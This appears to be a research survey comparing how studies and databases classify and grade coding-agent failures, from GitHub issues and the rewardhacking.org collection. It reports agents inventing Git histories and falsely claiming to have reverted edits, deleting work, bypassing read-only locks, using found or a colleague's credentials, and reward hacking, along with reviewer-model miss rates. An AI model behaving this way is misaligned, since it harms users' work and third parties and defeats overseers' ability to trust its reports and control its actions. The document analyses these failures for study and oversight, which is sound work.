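Al Hasan and Biswas distinguish deception from fabrication by whether the agent forged evidence. If an agent says it ran the tests and there is no sign that it did, they call it deception. If the agent also produces a fake test log, they call it fabrication. They count issue #7268 as fabrication. In that case, a user had told Claude to keep the existing architecture of a data collection layer. Claude rewrote it anyway, the new code crashed, and Claude invented a Git history to explain the crash.

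The distinction is useful because users often check a claim by looking at the log or the file history. If the assistant has invented the log, even a careful user may be misled. To find out, the user would have to rerun the tests or open the repository, and someone who uses an agent to save time has less reason to do that when the log looks normal.

The distinction between deception and fabrication is harder to apply to reports without a transcript. In issue #8549, the agent's false statement about `git diff` is deception if the agent only stated it, and fabrication if the agent displayed invented output. If the agent misread real output, neither label fits well. Al Hasan and Biswas use the issue as an example of deception because the agent also claimed to have reverted the file, and that claim is easier to classify.

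The researchers state that they use both words for "observable output patterns" and make no claim about the model's intent. This is sensible, because a GitHub issue can't show why a model produced a false sentence. A model may write that the tests pass because most reports of finished work contain such a line, and this misleads the user whether or not the model has anything like an aim to deceive. But the researchers don't keep to this rule, and their explanations of why models make false claims are weaker evidence than their counts. They define fabrication partly by its purpose, "to simulate task completion", and write elsewhere that agents make false claims to mask their inability to do the work.

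An agent's confession doesn't settle what it intended. In issue #7268, the agent wrote that it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its mistake, but it wrote this after the user had objected and after it had already given a false account of the same events.

Anyone quoting these figures also needs to be careful with the terms, because the same term can have different counts in different analyses. In their list of types, Al Hasan and Biswas count 53 cases of fabrication across the whole collection, but in a separate analysis of what the agents did, they count 60 during bug fixing alone.

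### The categories of rewardhacking.org

The public database rewardhacking.org is much larger, with 3,607 user reports from January 2025 to June 2026. Its compilers gathered the reports from GitHub issues, X, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model then assigned each report to one or more of fourteen categories. The database covers all kinds of agents and doesn't separate out coding agents.

*Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with the site's front page, appears to be by the site's compilers. It describes "over three thousand examples of reward hacking in the wild" and divides the problem into two categories. In apparent-success seeking, an agent does something that looks like the task without doing it. In over-eagerness, an agent pursues the task so hard that it overrides permissions or safeguards. The post attributes apparent-success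 seeking to training that scored a model largely on whether tests passed and whether a second model, trained on human preferences, rated the output highly. It attributes over-eagerness to further training meant to correct this sloppy work, which taught the model that finishing a task earns more reward overall than stopping at a safeguard.

The post uses "reward hacking" very broadly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines it as pursuing a strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. Deleting a failing test so that the rest pass is a clear case. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, it is less clear what score it could have been pursuing, and a user's complaint can't show that training caused the mistake. The phrase can therefore refer to all 3,607 reports or only to the 217 (6.0%) in the site's own reward hacking category.

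The category counts come from two other pages. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026), a guide to settings for OpenAI's agent, gives the fuller list. The largest categories are overeagerness, with 1,566 reports (43.4%), and "other misalignment", with 1,555 (43.1%). Destructive actions account for 622 reports (17.2%), sycophancy for 328 (9.1%) and unauthorised access for 237 (6.6%). Sycophancy here means that an agent accepts a user's false premise or tries to please instead of being correct. Among the smaller categories, 2.4% of reports involve metric spoofing and 1.2% involve test tampering, while hidden backdoors (0.4%) and self-modification (0.7%) are rarer still. Lebedel, who writes for StackOne, a company that sells permission controls for agents, gives the same figures for the larger categories in *AI Agent Failures Are a Permissions Problem*.

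The guide defines overeagerness as completing the stated task and also taking unauthorised actions. An agent that updates a README file after fixing a bug may therefore be overeager even if it has not overridden any safeguard. The LessWrong post seems to use a narrower definition, which requires the agent to have overridden a safeguard. The difference could change how hundreds of reports are classified, since unrequested edits are presumably more common than overridden safeguards.

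It is also unclear how accurately the language model applied the categories. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, checked a language model's judgements against human review and found it highly effective in unambiguous cases. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared a language model that looked for cheating in test runs with a simpler method that flagged suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two cases. The language model found two more, but missed one that thesc​ores revealed. Ambiguous cases are more of a problem, and METR found that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as reward hacking.

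Those models examined test runs, while the classifier for rewardhacking.org had only what users chose to post. It can probably recognise a report of deleted files fairly well. Overeagerness is harder to recognise because it depends on what the user asked for, and many reports leave out the prompt. Neither Lebedel nor the Codex guide gives a kappa or any other comparison with human labels. Checking even a few hundred labels by hand would make the 43.4% figure much easier to trust.

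### A catch-all of 43%

Every scheme needs a way to handle reports that fit none of its categories. Al Hasan and Biswas let their coders create a new code. The classifier for rewardhacking.org had "other misalignment", which Lebedel describes as a catch-all for anything it couldn't place elsewhere. This category holds 1,555 reports, nearly three times as many as Al Hasan and Biswas's whole collection and far more than the few odd cases a catch-all is useful for. Readers can learn almost nothing from the label about what happened in those reports.

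Such a large remainder suggests that the scheme lacks categories for common complaints. Several of its named categories, such as metric spoofing, self-modification and hidden backdoors, are concerns of researchers who study dangerous AI behaviour, but all three are rare in the reports. The scheme has no large category for breaking an explicit instruction, which was the most common failure among the 547 incidents. The Codex guide's examples of other misalignment are problems that a user would regard as quite different: an agent picks an incompatible library, rewrites working code in another style, or changes what a program does while claiming to preserve it.

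The size of the catch-all category makes the ranking of the others unreliable. If half of its reports were about assistants breaking instructions, a category for them would have about 780 reports, more than the destructive actions category has. Overeagerness might still come first, but some of its reports could fit the new category better.

Some reports labeled "other misalignment", the catch-all, may also have a named category. The Codex guide gives counts that add up to 4,852 labels, or about 1.3 per report, so some reports have more than one. The classifier may have used the catch-all only when no named category fit, or also for a second problem in a report that already had one. The totals are compatible with both, so the 1,555 reports with the catch-all label (43%) can't be taken as the share that the scheme failed to describe.

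Lebedel draws a stronger conclusion from the scheme than it supports. He notes that none of the thirteen categories with published counts describes a model being factually wrong, and that all describe an agent taking an action. He uses this to argue that companies should worry about what agents are permitted to do. But reports can only be sorted into categories the scheme includes, so the lack of one for factual errors doesn't show that users rarely complain about them. Sycophancy also fits his description poorly, since an agent can agree with a false premise without doing anything else.

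The compilers could shrink the catch-all category by open-coding a sample of it. Reading 200 of the 1,555 reports would probably reveal any large groups, and the classifier could then sort everything again with the new categories. Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research group Transluce published in 2026, evaluates 8,600 real transcripts for two categories of behaviour, which Rogero describes as overstating success and weakening monitoring or review. The paper needs no catch-all because it does not try to cover every complaint, but it would not cover an agent that deleted a folder and admitted it.

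### The two schemes compared

The table matches the main categories by their definitions. The Codex guide names ten of the fourteen categories on rewardhacking.org. The other four appear to be small, but a few failures matched to the catch-all in the last column may fit one of them better.

| Al Hasan and Biswas | Nearest category on rewardhacking.org | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation (40.4%) | Overeagerness (43.4%) or other misalignment (43.1%) | Poorly: overeagerness needs no explicit instruction, and an agent can break one by doing too little |
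| Destructive operations (24.5%) | Destructive actions (17.2%) | Well, though the site's category also includes corrupted files |
| Authorization bypass (18.3%) | Unauthorised access (6.6%) | Partly: an agent can read a password file that no control protects |
| Contextual forgetting (16.3%) | Other misalignment | No close match |
| Deception (15.7%) and fabrication (9.7%) | Other misalignment, or metric spoofing for invented results | Poorly |
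| Evasive repair, hiding an error instead of fixing it (2.4%) | Reward hacking (6.0%) or test tampering (1.2%) | Partly |
| No close match | Sycophancy (9.1%) | None |

Only the two destructive categories are similar enough to compare directly. But the collections used different sources and selection methods, so the difference between 24.5% and 17.2% doesn't show that coding agents delete more than other agents. The gap between authorization bypass and unauthorised access is even harder to interpret because the definitions differ on what an agent must do to exceed its permission.

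Al Hasan and Biswas use a single report, Issue #8549, to illustrate both constraint violation and deception. The categories for the other entries below follow the published definitions, but the classifier for rewardhacking.org might assign different ones.

| What the user reported | Al Hasan and Biswas | rewardhacking.org |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited `wrangler.toml` after an order not to modify existing code | Constraint violation | Overeagerness, if the classifier ignores the failed task |
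| It claimed to have reverted the edit | Deception | Other misalignment |
| It added an unsuitable library and the live system crashed | No obvious type; the researchers record a misconfigured tool as the cause | Other misalignment, or perhaps destructive actions |
| It called the work complete and pushed it without verification | Possibly false assurance | Possibly overeagerness |

The forbidden edit is hard to classify on rewardhacking.org. The Codex guide's definition of overeagerness requires the agent to complete the task, but this agent left the user with a system that didn't work. A strict reader would put the edit in the catch-all category, while a more relaxed one would count it as overeagerness because the agent changed something it had no permission to change.

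The false claim to have reverted a change is easier to classify but harder to find again. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, a researcher studying such claims can read the 86 incidents labeled as deception. On rewardhacking.org, they would probably have to search through 1,555 reports of "other misalignment", along with complaints about incompatible libraries and coding style.

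## Permission abuse: when an assistant acts beyond what it was allowed to do

The forbidden edit in issue #8549 is also permission abuse, meaning that the assistant went beyond what the user or the system had authorised, whether or not it crossed a technical barrier. Neither Al Hasan and Biswas nor rewardhacking.org has a category with that name. They divide such cases among constraint violation, authorization bypass, overeagerness and unauthorised access. Users write "without permission" more loosely, to mean that the assistant ignored an order, that it did more than they wanted, or that a permission prompt failed to appear, which may be a fault in the scaffolding.

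### Six kinds of complaint

An assistant can do roughly what the user wanted and still act without asking. In the November 2025 Cursor report, the user wanted the new feature but expected to approve the approach first. It is less clear whether an agent should ask first when the user raises a problem as a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the user's place, asking only questions such as why the code was slow. Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed something in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The same language model judged the results, and a human reviewer disagreed with it in three of ten cases. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the reviewer didn't consider a real change. Users presumably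 also differ on whether such edits count.

A constraint violation, in which the assistant breaks an instruction, is easier to recognise if the report quotes the instruction, as #8549 does. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and treats failing to follow rules and failing to limit actions as separate problems. It found that agents went against their users' wishes less often over time, but constraint violations made up a growing share of the remaining cases.

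An agent can also do work that nobody requested. In one report that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent working on a service migration also restructured the workspace and broke dependencies throughout it. If the user had told the agent to leave the structure alone, the restructuring would have been a constraint violation too.

Some agents use credentials they find during a task. In issue #9637, a user wanted help with a web service that was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, took secrets from a local configuration file and used them in a request, so the secrets ended up in an outside service's logs. Nothing prevented the agent from reading the file, but the user had not offered those secrets for this task. Al Hasan and Biswas use the case as their example of secrets leakage, a label that describes the harm but not the missing permission.

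Authorization bypass means getting around a technical control, as when Claude left its permitted directory. Elsewhere in their paper, Al Hasan and Biswas say this category includes commands that agents run without user verification. That wider definition would cover an agent that merely failed to ask, so their 100 incidents may mix two kinds of failure.

The sixth kind of complaint is about a faulty permission prompt, which is a software bug. The complaint from Codex user hani3 may be an example, but nobody in the thread established the cause. Anthropic documents a clearer case. Before version 2.1.236 of Claude Code, one kind of pre-approval stayed in force in auto mode, so the commands it covered ran without auto mode's usual review. A user who noticed such a command might well have blamed the model, although the fault was in the scaffolding.

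### What each permission mode lets through

To recognise a faulty permission prompt, an investigator has to know when the product should have asked. Claude Code's documentation shows in detail how much this varies. The last column of the table applies to a hypothetical case in which the agent deleted a project file with a shell command and the user complained.

| Mode | What happens before an action | What the deletion suggests |
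|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network access | The user approved it, a rule allowed it, or the prompt failed |
| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands, including deletion, run without a prompt inside the working folder | The scaffolding worked as documented |
| Auto | A second model reviews most shell commands and network access | The second model let it through, or a rule allowed it |
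| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would need a prompt | A rule allowed it, or the refusal failed |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs at once | The scaffolding worked as set, unless a deny rule covered the command |

Users can also write allow-rules, which pre-approve particular commands. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule that covers Python lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files, so Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode and restores them when the user returns to manual mode. The same command could therefore get a review in auto mode but none in manual mode, even though the user never edited the rule.

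The names of Claude Code's permission settings can mislead anyone who reads a report. "Don't ask" mode is restrictive, while the "don't ask again" button on a prompt gives the agent more freedom. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But if the user starts an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code stops enforcing that block and relies on its instruction to the model not to edit. If the model then edits a file, the user will probably report that plan mode is broken, even though the software worked as documented and the model did not follow its instruction.

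In auto mode, if a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block a push. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The reviewing model rereads it in the transcript at every check, and the message may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. If the assistant then pushes, the user will remember giving the order and will reasonably report a constraint violation. Only the transcript can show whether the order was still in the text that the assistant or the reviewing model received.

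The choice of product can matter more than the choice of model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless tasks that gave them a chance to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a set of production passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup. Across the benchmark, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Even so, an incident report that names only the model omits important information.

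### Questions that classify a case

An investigator can sort most cases by asking, in this order, what the user had said, what the settings allowed, whether a control blocked the action, whether the assistant knew it was overstepping, and whether it disclosed what it did.

The user's words come first because they determine whether there was any permission to exceed. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action, op, in a way that simplifies to:

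overeager(op) ⇔ op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. W(op) is what the action changes, R(op) is what it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as where keys are stored. An action is overeager if it falls outside A and either changes something or reads from a place in S. Neither harm nor the settings are part of the definition.

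Almost all the difficulty is in determining A, the set of actions the user permitted. The researchers could specify it for each of their scenarios, but users seldom list everything they permit. Lim and Neo use the term "effective mandate" for what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. It depends on the literal request, stated limits, permissive phrases such as "do whatever it takes", and approvals from earlier in the session. They then ask whether the task strictly required the action, whether the action would surprise the user, and whether it crossed a stated limit or only an implied one.

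In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt described the permitted scope, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed only that description. Incident #8549 involved an agent breaking a clear written limit, which Claude Code did not do in that test, although real sessions are longer and messier.

Even a model used only to check for a user's consent can misjudge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test in which the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite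 the project's shared history.

The permission settings show whether the scaffolding worked correctly, but they don't authorize the assistant to do more than the user requested. Even if the mode allowed the command, the investigator still has to compare it with what the user wanted.

A case counts as authorization bypass if a control blocked the action and the agent then got the same result another way. An agent that was never blocked may have broken an instruction or done more than it was asked to, but it did not bypass a control.

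Nobody can observe what a model knows, so in practice the investigator checks whether the text it received stated the rule or who owned the file, and whether its output shows any sign that it took this into account. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action. The agent may take too much initiative in pursuing the user's goal, or make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a private one. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. A user who finds a deleted branch usually can't tell which of these caused it, and planted instructions would make the report a matter for the security team.

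Disclosure comes last because it can't make an unauthorised action authorised, but it does affect how far the agent strayed. In Lim and Neo's scoring, an agent that makes an unrequested but reversible change scores better on staying within its mandate if it tells the user and explains how to undo the change. Its score for consequences is the same either way, because telling the user doesn't change the action's effects. Silence differs from a false statement, which Lim and Neo score separately and Al Hasan and Biswas would label deception.

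### Two borderline cases

Suppose a user discusses a change with an agent and tells it to go ahead. The change requires editing a file that turns out to be read-only, and the agent removes the protection and makes the edit. Lim and Neo created this situation in the same 100 sessions.

The user asked for the change but didn't mention the lock on the file. Lim and Neo don't count the user's go-ahead as permission to remove the lock, because the user gave it before anyone knew the file was locked. If the mode let the agent run the necessary commands without a prompt, the scaffolding worked as configured. The case still fits authorization bypass, because a control refused the edit.

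Bypassing a file's read-only protection is a borderline case because the agent may not be able to tell from the error message whether somebody protected the file on purpose or its settings are wrong. Developers who see such an error often just fix the settings. In Lim and Neo's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. Lim and Neo then added a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, which suggests that they had been treating the protection as a fault to repair. Kimi K3 still had 13 sessions that counted as bypasses, though in one of them it changed the permission, reread the rule and then left the file alone.

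In one session without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a protection, removed it, described the removal as a routine repair and didn't mention it again in the remaining sixty messages. A user who skimmed the session would probably have believed the file was still locked. Authorization bypass is the right label with or without the written rule. With the rule, the case is also a constraint violation and stronger evidence of a problem with the model.

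One case in Anthropic's log of its own incidents is harder to label. An employee told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one whose name matched best and tried to delete it.

The user had authorised the agent to cancel one job and left it to work out which. Anthropic doesn't give the permission mode, but the agent evidently had enough access to make the attempt. Anthropic includes the case as an example of what auto mode would block, and doesn't mention the agent getting around a control that had refused it, so this isn't authorization bypass. Whether the agent knew it might be overstepping depends on whether the list of jobs gave their owners, which it could have checked, or only their names, in which case it was guessing. It could have told the user which job it had picked before deleting anything,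 but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

An agent that acts on a job without asking may be guessing that the job belongs to the user. If it belongs to a colleague, the agent may have destroyed someone else's work. When the guess is right, the agent has done what the user wanted and few people would file a report, so a collection of reports will miss these cases even though the agent behaved the same way. Anthropic avoids this problem by instructing the reviewing model to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

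### How often users approve, and how often they switch checks off

Anthropic published its own usage figures for Claude Code in August 2026, when it announced the change to auto mode as the default. It used them to argue that manual prompts work badly. The figures predate the change.

Users rejected about 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode gave an earlier figure: users accepted 93% of requests, so they rejected about 7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The 3% covers only prompts that users saw. Commands that run under an allow-rule or in bypass mode don't produce prompts, so users who have switched prompts off contribute little or nothing to the figure.

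Most commands are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects.

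Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Someone who once clicked the button for a harmless test command counts the same as someone who works with all checks off every day, and Anthropic doesn't give separate shares for bypass mode and "don't ask again". The figure therefore doesn't show that 62% of users switch the checks off.

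Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A small number of heavy users could account for much of this, since the figure counts sessions rather than users. It excludes unattended runs and doesn't show how many of these sessions took place in isolated environments, the only places where Anthropic recommends using bypass mode.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with allow-rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with an allow-rule has one that allows almost anything. Otherwise, about 24% of active users have such a rule.

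Users who complain that the agent never asked for permission may have set it not to ask, perhaps months earlier and for a different task. An investigator should check the settings file before assuming that a prompt failed.

### Whether access amounts to permission

A developer who finds broad permissions in the settings can argue that the user authorised the action. Claude Code displays a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session in bypass mode, and asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The user could have used the mode only in an isolated environment, left the prompts on or written a deny rule. If the agent then deletes a folder, it has used access that the user knowingly gave it, and no control has failed. The user also chose the mode for its convenience, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the risk.

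An assistant with access to do something hasn't necessarily been asked to do it. A permission mode determines whether anyone checks an action before it runs, not what the task is. Someone who turns off prompts so that tests can run overnight hasn't asked the agent to delete anything. Lim and Neo apply this principle even to permissive language in the request itself. In their scoring, a phrase such as "do whatever it takes" never authorizes a destructive or external action that it doesn't name.

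This reply can go too far. Anthropic's rule that the agent's own choices are unauthorised makes sense for an automatic check, where a mistaken block usually just means another attempt. It would be a poor rule for assigning blame, because any request leaves some choices to the agent. Lim and Neo sensibly exempt steps the task strictly requires, such as updating other code that the requested change would break.

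The argument from consent is also weaker outside bypass mode. A user who works in auto mode because they never opened the settings didn't choose it, so the developer bears more responsibility for what it lets through. In manual mode the user explicitly approves the command, but may not have read it. Anthropic distinguishes approving an action from asking for it. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, both for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested that harm. Of the manually approved sessions in this group, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted production data, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to the modes, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

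Much of the dispute comes from confusing who should bear the loss with whether the assistant exceeded its instructions. A user who accepted warnings and skipped precautions can be partly to blame for the loss and still have filed an accurate report of permission abuse, because whether the assistant exceeded its instructions depends on the request. When sorting reports, a developer should give more weight to the request, because a report from bypass mode is evidence of how the model behaves when almost nothing else will stop it. Closing such reports as the user's own choice would discard that evidence.

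The user's consent matters least when the agent affects someone else. Lim and Neo also tested what agents do when their own credentials fail and a named colleague's are available. The models used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the work from the colleague's account, and when the simulated user objected, it used the account again to withdraw the submission. The colleague hadn't agreed to any of this, even if the user had accepted every warning. The low rates may understate the problem, since in some sessions the agent never came across the credentials.

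## Severity levels: how harm is graded and why scales disagree

Severity scales for incidents with AI assistants differ on whether they grade the damage an assistant did or what it did without permission and the damage it could have done. The same event can therefore be minor on one scale and severe on another. For example, an agent submitted work from a colleague's account and then withdrew it, so it probably did little lasting damage. An investigator could still call the incident serious, because the agent had no right to use the account and could have done far more with it.

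### What a grade can measure

In the November 2025 report from the Cursor forum, the agent overwrote files with their last committed versions. An investigator could grade that case in at least six ways.

| Measure | The Cursor case | What the investigator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damage | Anything from none to a serious loss | How much uncommitted work the files held |
| Reversibility | Poor, since Git can't restore what nobody committed | Whether the editor or a backup kept a copy |
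| Cost of repair | The time it takes to rewrite the lost code | How long the user spent on it |
| People affected | One, as far as the post shows | Who else depended on the files |
| Potential damage | All uncommitted work in those files | What else the command could have reached |
| Oversight needed to stop it | Little: a prompt before each command might have been enough | Which controls were on |

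These measures can conflict. Permanently losing ten minutes' work is an irreversible but trivial harm, while a single command may end an outage that affects thousands of people. Most scales still give each incident one grade. They define each level with a short description or example, called an anchor, and leave graders to weigh the measures against one another.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* avoids part of this problem by grading ten types of harm separately, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how he built the tool and does not claim that a score means the same amount of harm in every category. But users of the repository's *Incident View* can sort incidents by their highest score in any category, which ranks a 4 for financial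 loss equally with a 4 for physical harm.

### Severity and priority

Priority is how soon the developer intends to act on a report, which is separate from how severe the incident was. In the Cursor thread, the user and a staff member both used the word "high", but the user was rating the severity and the staff member was giving the report's priority when escalating it.

Users often judge severity and priority at once. One Claude Code user began the title of issue #7542 with "P0 Critical AI Safety Issue". P0 is a common label for the most urgent priority, while "critical" is usually a severity level. According to Al Hasan and Biswas's summary, an agent noticed a process using 401% of CPU, about four processor cores' worth, and made matters worse by starting more background servers. The user can describe what this did to their computer but has little basis for setting the priority, which also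 depends on how many other people have the problem and how hard it is to fix.

Severity and priority can differ widely. The $2,400 cloud bill was a severe loss for one user, but Al Hasan and Biswas found only two incidents of this kind. A developer might reasonably start with a faulty approval prompt that adds only a few clicks for each user but annoys thousands of them. A security flaw with no victims may come before either, because an attacker could exploit it at any time. Outsiders who see only a priority label therefore can't tell how much harm a report describes.

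### Five points, from negligible to critical

Al Hasan and Biswas graded their 547 incidents on a five-point scale inspired by CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Security teams use CVSS to score software flaws from 0 to 10, with a formula that combines separate judgements about how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and what the attack could do. The five-point scale has similar level names but no formula, so graders choose a level by comparing each incident with the scale's anchors.

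| Level | Definition | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code, or wasting $2,400 on cloud services | 150 (27.4%) |
| 4, high | Severe but recoverable failure that needs extensive manual work | Inventing a Git history to hide errors | 176 (32.2%) |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Commenting out security logic to get past failing tests | 221 (40.4%) for levels 1 to 3 together |
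| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Unjustified refactoring | |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | None given | |

Neither example for the critical level is clearly critical. The deleted code comes from issue #6787, where the user reported that in an eight-hour session an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The user also wrote that this compromised 23 days of development. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the loss as 23 days of work in one place and more than eight hours in another. A grader would need to know whether Git or a backup still held the code. If it did, the incident fits the definition of high better than critical, however many lines the agent deleted.

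The cloud bill built up over six months, so the harm was not immediate, and a refund would have reversed it. The definition of the top level doesn't mention amounts, although a grader might understandably want to place a surprise bill of $2,400 there because of its size.

The example for the high level is different because it describes something the agent did rather than the harm that followed. In that incident, issue #7268, the agent had also rewritten a data collection layer that then crashed, so the case as a whole may deserve a 4. But a grader who follows the example literally would give a 4 to any invented log, even one that the user recognised as fake at once. If researchers then found that fabrication was an unusually severe category, that result would partly reflect the choice of example.

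Al Hasan and Biswas did not rate every case of data loss critical, or every case of system degradation high or critical. They found data loss in 170 incidents but rated only 150 incidents of any kind critical, so at least 20 cases of data loss got a lower grade. They found system degradation, the most common consequence, in 411 incidents. They rated only 326 incidents high or critical, so at least 85 cases of degradation were graded medium or lower.

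Severity also varied with the task. High or critical failures made up 65.1% of those in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup and configuration, while for optimisation and documentation, more than half were medium or lower. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", meaning the agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, since an agent that only reads files can't delete them, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Nearly half of the documentation failures could still be high or critical, and there were only 46 failures in documentation and 18 in optimisation. Users may also be less willing to report a bad explanation than a broken server, in which case milder failures are missing from both groups of tasks, possibly in unequal numbers.

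### Four levels on rewardhacking.org

The language model that sorted the 3,607 reports on rewardhacking.org also graded the severity of harm. According to *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, it rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of reports, minor and recoverable in 38.1%, involving significant recovery costs in 17.1%, and severe or irreversible in 3.4%. These shares add up to 99.3%, and rounding can't explain the whole gap, so about 25 reports have no published grade, perhaps because they contained too little information.

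The compilers' post, *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, describes a range from "minor inconveniences" to "catastrophes worth thousands of dollars". Thousands of dollars is a low threshold for a catastrophe compared with industrial accidents, or even with ordinary computer failures in a large company. The post attributes the small losses to the small jobs people currently give agents, which is a fair point about any grade that counts only actual damage. An agent that ignores a backup warning on a hobby project will get a low grade, even though it might do the same with a hospital's records.

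The Codex guide calls destructive actions the main driver of significant recovery costs, but it gives no figures for how many reports are in both groups. The groups are almost equal in size (17.2% of reports are about destructive actions), but that doesn't show how much they overlap. A deleted file may have been trivial to restore, and an agent can create a lot of repair work without deleting anything.

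### Why one collection looks three times as severe

Al Hasan and Biswas put 326 of their 547 incidents (59.6%) in the top two levels of their severity scale. On rewardhacking.org, the top two levels account for 20.5%. Someone comparing only these percentages might think that the first group of users had encountered much more dangerous agents.

Much of the difference may come from which reports the researchers discarded before grading, because the same 326 incidents make up a very different share of the reports at each stage of filtering.

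| Group | Size | High or critical incidents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents | 547 | 59.6% |
| Issues selected by the language models | 789 | 41.3% |
| All issues collected | 16,586 | 2.0% |

The 2.0% is a share of 16,586 issue reports, which include feature requests and setup problems. It isn't a failure rate, which would require counting the sessions in which an agent could have failed. Nobody graded the issues that the language models discarded, so some severe incidents may be among them.

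Filtering raises the severe share because it removes mild cases. The human readers rejected bugs that had no effect on anyone's work, which must have left the lowest level of the scale nearly empty. On rewardhacking.org, negligible reports are the largest group. Removing them and the ungraded reports would raise the share in the top two levels to 35%, which alone would close more than a third of the gap.

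The anchors could account for most of the remaining difference. Both scales have a level for harm that the user can recover from, but rewardhacking.org calls it "minor" and places it second from the bottom, while Al Hasan and Biswas call it "severe" and place it second from the top. If a user spends an afternoon restoring code, one grader might focus on the recovery and another on the lost time. If the classifier for rewardhacking.org had graded the 547 incidents and considered all 176 high cases minor, the share in its top two levels would have been at most 27.4%. Moving that one boundary could therefore change the share by 32 percentage points, although the classifier would surely have graded some of those cases higher, since "significant recovery costs" describes them well.

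Issue #8549 would probably fall near this boundary. The user lost multiple hours but recovered with an emergency rollback, which seems to fit the definition of "high". On rewardhacking.org, it would belong in the third of four levels if the classifier gave more weight to the lost hours, or the second if it gave more weight to the rollback.

The incidents themselves may also differ in severity between collections. Posting a complaint on X takes a minute, and people do it for odd or funny failures as well as serious ones. Filing an issue on GitHub takes longer, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible, severe failures. Researchers would have to grade the same few hundred reports on both scales to separate this difference from the effects of filtering and anchors.

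### A near miss

Issue #9551, whose title includes the words "Agent Near-Disaster", is hard to grade on either scale. An eight-day-old documentation file led the agent to conclude that a working login system was broken and to propose replacing it. The agent later wrote, "I would have broken a working production system."

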